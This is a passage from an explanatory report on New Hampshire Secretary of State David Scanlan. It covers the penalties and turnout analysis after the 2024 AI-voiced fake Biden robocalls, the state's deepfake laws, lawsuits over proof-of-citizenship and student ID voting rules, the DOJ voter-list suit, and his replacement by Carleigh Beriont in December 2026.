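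Four days after the order, Kramer said that he would not pay the voters, and he had also refused to pay the FCC, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. On 4 June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue such penalties because they are not binding, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. To collect a penalty, the Justice Department has to sue within five years of the FCC's order and prove the case afresh, which gives it until the end of September 2029 for Kramer's fine. Of the parties facing the main penalties, only Lingo agreed to pay, in its case $1 million.

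The federal rule on AI voices may also loosen. In September 2026 the FCC asked for comments on a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political callers use artificial voices in calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. Swenson (2026) reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply. The request concerns consent, so it would not legalise the false caller ID for which the FCC fined Kramer.

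### Whether the calls changed turnout

Scanlan told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that it was hard to know whether anyone had stayed at home because of the fake Biden call. He added that Democratic turnout was a record for a primary in which a sitting president was seeking a second term. The previous high was about 112,000 voters in 1980, when Jimmy Carter faced Edward Kennedy. The state's population had grown by about half since then, so although more people voted in 2024, turnout was well below the 1980 level as a share of residents.

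Shortly before the primary, Scanlan predicted about 88,000 Democratic ballots, but voters cast some 36,000 more than that. The fake calls are therefore unlikely to have reduced turnout by much. A small reduction is still possible, because the write-in campaign was bringing people to the polls at the same time, and news coverage of the calls may have brought a few more.

The 9,581 calls equal less than 8 percent of the Democratic ballots cast. Even if each call had kept one Phillips voter at home, adding those votes back would have left Biden ahead by about 45,000. A more plausible effect, such as one person deterred for every hundred calls, would be fewer than 100 votes. Field experiments have generally found that ordinary prerecorded calls urging people to vote barely affect turnout, though few of those calls used a president's voice.

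All three voters in the civil case recognized that the calls were fake and voted. Their experience is poor evidence of how other recipients responded, since someone who was fooled might never have found out or might be too embarrassed to sue.

A proper test of the calls' effect on turnout would match Voice Broadcasting's call records with the checklists on which local officials mark who has voted. Kramer's file was labelled as a list of people who voted in the 2020 Democratic primary. If it held more names than the company dialled, and the order was arbitrary, researchers could compare turnout among people who got the call with turnout among those who did not. The comparison would still measure the combined effect of the call and two days of warnings from officials and reporters to ignore it.

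### Scanlan and the deepfake laws

Scanlan gave his fullest statement on AI in testimony to the Senate subcommittee on 16 April 2024. He said AI was "only a tool to accomplish the goal" and that a live impersonator could have done the same. He worried about how easy the impersonation had been and what someone might do with video. He wanted officials to respond quickly to false messages, and a disclosure on any message to voters that contained AI-generated content.

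The New Hampshire statutes in the civil case support Scanlan's view of AI as a tool. One requires prerecorded political messages to identify who is behind them and who is paying for them, and the other prohibits callers from knowingly misrepresenting where a political call comes from. Both predate the fake Biden calls and neither is about AI, but the magistrate found that Kramer had broken them.

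The General Court nevertheless added two laws about deepfakes in 2024, neither of which the Secretary of State enforces. House Bill 1596, which was still pending when Scanlan testified, restricts deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election unless they carry a prominent disclosure. A candidate can ask a court to stop an undisclosed deepfake and can claim damages. House Bill 1432 made it a felony to knowingly create or distribute a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to harass, defame or otherwise harm them. Prosecutors enforce that law, and victims can also sue.

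Scanlan described House Bill 1596 to the senators without formally endorsing it. He wanted similar protection for election officials, because a fake could damage their credibility too. He also called for disclosure on all AI-generated messages to voters, which went further than the bill. It is unclear how well the law would work against a repeat of the January 2024 calls. Someone who sends an anonymous call through a spoofed number is unlikely to attach a disclosure, and a defendant could argue again that a president who is not on the ballot is not a candidate.

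Scanlan focused on educating voters before the 2024 general election. In September, his office released three 90-second videos, paid for with a federal election security grant, in which AI-animated statues of famous New Hampshire figures warn viewers about misinformation, phishing and AI. Scanlan closes the one on AI with "After all, we made statues talk!" The award nomination cites a poll in which 91 percent of residents were confident that their own vote had been counted accurately in November 2024. The nomination includes no evidence that the videos contributed to this confidence or helped anyone spot a fake.

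The nomination also quotes Scanlan as saying that "the voters have to take some responsibility, too" and should not believe everything they see. In his recorded comments on AI, he discussed only deception in elections, the part of the subject his job covered.

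## Election law disputes and the loss of the office, 2024 to 2026

The General Court re-elected Scanlan unopposed to a two-year term in the first week of December 2024. Steinhauser (2024) reported in *On the trail* that he planned to put "the finishing touches" on projects under way. His staff had spent two years upgrading databases, and polling places would now get new ballot-counting machines. Some voters had waited more than an hour that November. Scanlan saw the lines partly as a sign of high turnout, but he admitted that some were too long and promised to help those towns. He also wanted to recruit more poll workers and pledged to defend the 2028 primary.

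603 Forward, the Democratic group that had attacked Scanlan in 2022, responded to his re-election with an email headed "Anti-Voter Scanlan", accusing him of supporting two of the most restrictive changes to voter registration in the state's history. He called the group a "special interest dark money group" that would never like his office. In the remarks Steinhauser quoted, he did not deny supporting the changes. He said he wanted every qualified voter to take part, "but they should be prepared to show that they are in fact qualified". In 2022 he had said he had no legislative priorities, but he was now defending the idea behind the state's newest registration law, which other people had written.

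### The proof-of-citizenship law

House Bill 1569 took effect on 11 November 2024, six days after the presidential election. New Hampshire had required proof of citizenship for years, but people without documents to prove it could sign a qualified voter affidavit, a sworn statement that exposed them to prosecution if they lied. The law ended that option and required people registering to provide a birth certificate, a passport, naturalisation papers or "other reasonable documentation". It also abolished the challenged voter affidavit, which had let people vote after officials accepted a challenge to their eligibility.

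Representative Bob Lynn sponsored HB 1569 and Governor Sununu signed it, though neither thought the state had a problem with voter fraud, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *New Hampshire Youth Movement v. David M. Scanlan* (2026). The court's account of how the bill passed does not mention Scanlan. He had worked with lawmakers on Senate Bill 418, but there is less evidence that he did so on HB 1569. His public comments show that he approved of its aim, but they don't show that he asked for it.

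Voting-rights groups and several individuals sued Scanlan and Attorney General Formella. The two officials conceded that the changes would stop some eligible people from voting. The remaining questions were how many, and whether the state had a good enough reason for the changes.

Between late April and 10 November 2024, 14,737 people used the affidavit to prove their citizenship, about one in ten of those who registered. Most did so on the day of the general election. In Durham, the state's largest college town, more than 1,000 of about 2,500 new voters relied on it that day. Michael Herron, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, used survey data to estimate that between 5,433 and 31,291 eligible voters had no acceptable document, and that at least 89,934 more had one but could not get it within a day. Even the lower end of the first range is large for a state where a single vote can decide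 a House seat.

Towns and cities first used the new rules in their 2025 local elections. Observers from the New Hampshire Campaign for Voting Rights, a nonpartisan group, counted at least 146 people whom officials turned away, most because they lacked citizenship papers. Some may have come back later, but the group could watch only about 20 polling places that March, when more than 100 towns voted.

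Those turned away included Earl Rinker III, an 89-year-old former Manchester ward clerk who had voted in New Hampshire for over 70 years. He had moved to another ward and went home to fetch proof of his address. When he returned, officials told him he also needed proof of citizenship. State investigators later told the ward to accept his earlier registration, but he did not go back.

Scanlan did not write the law, but he was responsible for explaining it to local officials, and his office did this badly. It first told them to accept a document if it made citizenship more likely than not, then dropped that standard from later guidance. It told them to refuse Global Entry cards, which the federal government issues to approved travellers. By the trial Scanlan had decided that the cards were acceptable, but his office had not corrected its guidance. His election director testified that she would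 need legal advice before telling a local official whether an unlisted document counted. The office did not try to track how many people the law kept from voting.

In 2025, legislators softened the law with House Bill 464, which let voters use an earlier registration elsewhere in New Hampshire as proof of citizenship. That provision would have covered Rinker. The bill also gave local officials access to state birth and motor vehicle records. It helped first-time voters from other states less, because New Hampshire does not hold their birth and marriage certificates.

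Chief Judge Samantha Elliott heard the case over nine days between 9 and 20 February 2026, according to the state's *Request for Rulings of Law* (2026). Scanlan testified about the facts. The state had also listed him as an expert witness, but it offered no expert evidence.

On 28 May Elliott ruled that abolishing the affidavits violated the US Constitution because the significant burden on voters outweighed the state's minimal gain. An expert had found 47 cases of wrongful voting among roughly 8.3 million votes between 1998 and 2024, and only eight noncitizens who might have voted, according to an Associated Press story carried by AM 870 The Answer. NHPR reported that only one person had faced prosecution for knowingly voting as a noncitizen in that time, and that a handful of other permanent residents had voted because election officials were confused.

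Known cases leave out anyone who was never caught, and a signature does not confirm citizenship the way a passport does, but the state produced no estimate of undetected cases to weigh against the thousands of eligible voters without citizenship papers. Elliott's reasoning is weaker on the challenged voter affidavit. She found no evidence that anyone had ever used one to overcome another person's challenge, so the harm from losing it lay in the future. That harm was plausible, though, because activists had tried to challenge voters in bulk in November 2024, and the attorney general's office had to tell local officials that the challenges were groundless.

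The case mattered outside New Hampshire because President Trump was pushing for proof-of-citizenship rules nationally. Elliott ruled only that New Hampshire could not take away this way of proving citizenship. As Ramer and Carr Smyth (2026) noted in *Federal judge says New Hampshire must make it easier to prove citizenship*, she did not decide whether a state may require such proof.

Scanlan said he would bring the affidavits back. He also pointed out that registrants still needed documents proving their identity, age and address, according to *Federal Judge Strikes Down Voter Registration Restriction Law* (2026). His office said the surviving parts of the law would "still increase trust and confidence" in elections, the Laconia Daily Sun reported. His office did not have to say this to comply, so it is fair to read it as Scanlan's own view.

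The attorney general's office appealed in June and asked for a pause on the ruling before the state primary on 8 September, according to DeWitt (2026) in *Weeks before election, state appeals ruling striking down proof-of-citizenship voting law*. The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit refused the request on 4 September. Rivas (2026) reported in *Appeals court keeps block on New Hampshire voting restrictions* that the judges thought the state had moved too slowly to claim an emergency. They also worried that voters who had heard from Scanlan that affidavits would be available might arrive without papers.

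The affidavits therefore remain in use during the appeal. In November a group of Republican-led states backed New Hampshire, arguing that fetching citizenship documents is "only ordinary inconvenience" (Childers, 2026, *GOP argues New Hampshire citizenship law's benefits are greater than burden*).

### Student identification cards

In April 2026 Governor Kelly Ayotte, a Republican, signed House Bill 323, which removed student cards from the identification that voters can show to get a ballot. Scanlan then sent local officials a memo telling them not to accept student cards from people registering, requesting an absentee ballot or checking in to vote, according to *New Hampshire's new election chief vows to help students vote* (Cohen, 2026), an article from the voting-rights advocacy outlet Democracy Docket.

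The Coalition for Open Democracy, a plaintiff in the citizenship case, sued again, this time over HB 323. It argued that legislators had known the law would burden young voters, and that Scanlan's memo interpreting the law went further than the law itself.

A federal judge left the law in force on 2 October but ordered Scanlan to revise his instructions. The order let officials consider a student card as evidence of a voter's identity, according to Rivas (2026), in *Supreme Court lets New Hampshire fully ban student IDs for voting*. A law can stop a card from proving identity by itself and still let officials look at it. Richard Winger, who runs the website Ballot Access News, thought that HB 323 was unclear on this point but that a card might still help a voter with no other identification (Winger (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Stays Lower Court Order*). Judges normally grant such an early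 order only when the plaintiffs are likely to win, so the district court presumably thought Scanlan had overreached.

On 14 October the First Circuit refused to suspend the order, according to a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers (Erikson (2026), in *Statement Of Plaintiff's Counsel On First Circuit's Denial Of Stay*). On 22 October, twelve days before the midterm elections, the US Supreme Court suspended it by 8 votes to 1. The majority thought the lower court had changed the rules too close to an election, contrary to a principle that courts trace to *Purcell v. Gonzalez* (2006). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented because, in her view, the order had not rewritten New Hampshire law and was only meant to stop officials from misleading voters about it.

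The Supreme Court paused the order about Scanlan's instructions while the state's appeal continues, as Henderson (2026) explained in *Student ID Voting*. The justices did not rule on whether the ban on student cards is lawful, so Cohen's later statement that they had upheld it overstates the decision. No court has finally decided whether Scanlan's memo misread the law.

Timing had counted against the state in September and in its favour in October, but the two outcomes are compatible. Each left in place what Scanlan's office had most recently told voters, first that affidavits would be available and later that student cards would not be accepted.

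### The statewide voter list

In the summer of 2025 the US Justice Department asked the states for their complete voter lists, including personal data that is not public. It said it wanted to check whether states were keeping the lists accurate. Scanlan refused in July and was one of the first Republican election chiefs to do so, according to Cohen. He told the department it had no authority to demand the list. He also declined to answer some of its questions about election systems because the answers could create a cybersecurity risk.

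The U.S. Justice Department sued New Hampshire and about 30 other states, relying mainly on Title III of the Civil Rights Act of 1960. Congress passed Title III so that federal officials could inspect election records where local officials were keeping Black citizens from voting. The U.S. attorney general can demand records under it, but the demand must be in writing and state its basis and purpose.

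Judge Joseph Laplante, an appointee of President George W. Bush, dismissed the Justice Department's New Hampshire suit on 29 June 2026. *New Hampshire asks appeals court to quickly dismiss DOJ's voter roll grab* (Cohen, 2026) reported that he rejected the department's argument that Title III lets it compel a state to hand over an entire voter database. *Federal judge denies effort by Trump administration* (WPLG, 2026), an Associated Press story, called the dismissal another setback for the department.

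The department appealed, and on 1 September Scanlan asked the First Circuit to end the case without full written arguments. He argued that the department's letter had stated a purpose but no basis, and that the law does not make a state guess the basis from the purpose. "This is not a high bar," he added in the motion. The wording of the statute strongly supports his argument, but a victory on that ground alone would not protect the list for long, because the department could send a new letter that stated a basis. Laplante's reasoning, as Cohen described it, would be harder for the department to overcome.

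The First Circuit turned down the request on 16 September, so the appeal is proceeding normally (Cohen 2026, *Appeals court rejects New Hampshire's bid*). The refusal is little indication of who will win. By December the department had lost all of these cases in the trial courts, Cohen reported, and the full Sixth Circuit had declined to revive its suit against Michigan.

Scanlan was resisting a Republican administration over a demand that many of Trump's supporters favoured. That is hard to reconcile with 603 Forward's portrayal of him, and it supports his claim that he ran the office without regard to party.

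### Minor parties

In *New Hampshire Gets a New Secretary of State*, Winger (2026) wrote that Gardner and Scanlan had both been "very hostile to minor parties". Nominees of a party that fell short of 4 percent at the last election can still petition for places on the ballot. For the party itself to qualify by petition, it needs signatures equal to 3 percent of the last vote for governor, which parties have managed only twice. Legislators have proposed easier rules many times, and Winger blames the failure of those bills on opposition from the two Secretaries.

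Most of his examples date from Gardner's time, including the 1996 increase in the threshold from 3 to 4 percent. He may also overstate the Secretaries' influence, since Republican and Democratic legislators have their own reasons to keep rivals off the ballot. But if Scanlan did lobby against these bills, he went beyond the job as he had described it in 2022, which was to follow the legislature's wishes.

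Winger's one detailed complaint about Scanlan concerns Aaron Day, a candidate for federal office in 2026. Scanlan kept Day off the ballot because the address on Day's voter registration was out of date. Day sued, and a court ordered relief. Scanlan's position was weak because the US Supreme Court had held in *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995) that states cannot add to the Constitution's qualifications for Congress. It also seems inconsistent with his 2023 decision to leave Trump on the primary ballot, though he may have thought he was following state law both times, since he had found no statute that let him exclude Trump. Still, one mistaken ruling about an address is weak evidence of hostility. Winger's article includes no reply from Scanlan.

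### The vote of 2 December 2026

On 3 November Democrats won 15 of the 24 Senate seats and more than 290 of the 400 in the House. Two weeks later Scanlan, who still voted in Republican primaries, held a news conference at the State House to ask the new majority to keep him. "I am a proven quantity," he said. He told legislators that they could choose a leader who had run solid elections "in a nonpartisan way" or "pick a partisan to run the office", Rogers reported.

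Three Democrats wanted the job: Carleigh Beriont, who chaired the select board in the coastal town of Hampton and had run for Congress earlier that year; James Butler, a former adviser to Senator Maggie Hassan; and Patrick Long, a state representative from Manchester. All three said the office should do more for voting rights. Some Democrats also saw the post as a way for a rising politician to become known, which lent some support to Scanlan's warning about partisans. The party held a straw poll, and Beriont became its agreed candidate on 24 November, according to *Beriont of Hampton Confirmed She's Democrats' Consensus Candidate for Secretary of State* (Tracy, 2026).

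Beriont argued that the November results justified a new direction. She promised to expand access to the ballot and register more young people. Matherly attributed Scanlan's defeat to Democrats' frustration with recent Republican election laws, especially those on citizenship and student cards. Scanlan had no vote on either law, but he had defended both in court, and critics had come to hold his guidance on each against him.

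Beriont won by 246 votes to 154. The two chambers have 424 seats, of which Democrats had won at least 306, so at most 118 members belonged to another party or none. Even if all 118 voted for Scanlan, at least 36 Democrats must have voted for him too. If the ballot was secret, as it was in 2022, they could have done so without their party knowing.

| | December 2022 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
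| Votes for Scanlan | 237 | 154 |
| Votes for his opponent | 175 | 246 |
| Fewest Democrats who can have backed him | 23 | 36 |
| As a share of Democratic members | 11 percent | 12 percent |

These are minimums, and the true shares could have moved differently, but they do not suggest that his support among Democrats had collapsed. The number of Republicans fell sharply, however. In 2022, 214 were present, nearly 100 more than could have been present in 2026. Scanlan fell 47 votes short of a majority. The disputes over election law help explain why Democrats wanted to replace him, and the November elections gave them enough seats to do it.

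Beriont is the first woman to hold the office. After the vote she said that only 7 percent of the state's 18-year-olds had been registered that spring, calling this "an invitation to us" rather than "an indictment of young people". She also said that she wanted to be Secretary of State for Republicans as well as Democrats, according to Fisher (2026), in *Beriont takes Secretary of State job, beating Scanlan*. Accounts differ on when she took over. Winger wrote on 3 December that Scanlan had left office the day before, while Matherly called Beriont the "next" Secretary.

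The lawsuits named Scanlan as the holder of the office, so under federal court rules Beriont automatically replaces him in them. She cannot drop the citizenship appeal alone, because the attorney general is also a defendant and his office is running the defence. She can more easily change the student card memo. The Supreme Court paused an order requiring the Secretary to rewrite it, but she can still revise it voluntarily, as long as the new version follows HB 323. To bring back student cards as full identification, she would need the General Court to change the law.
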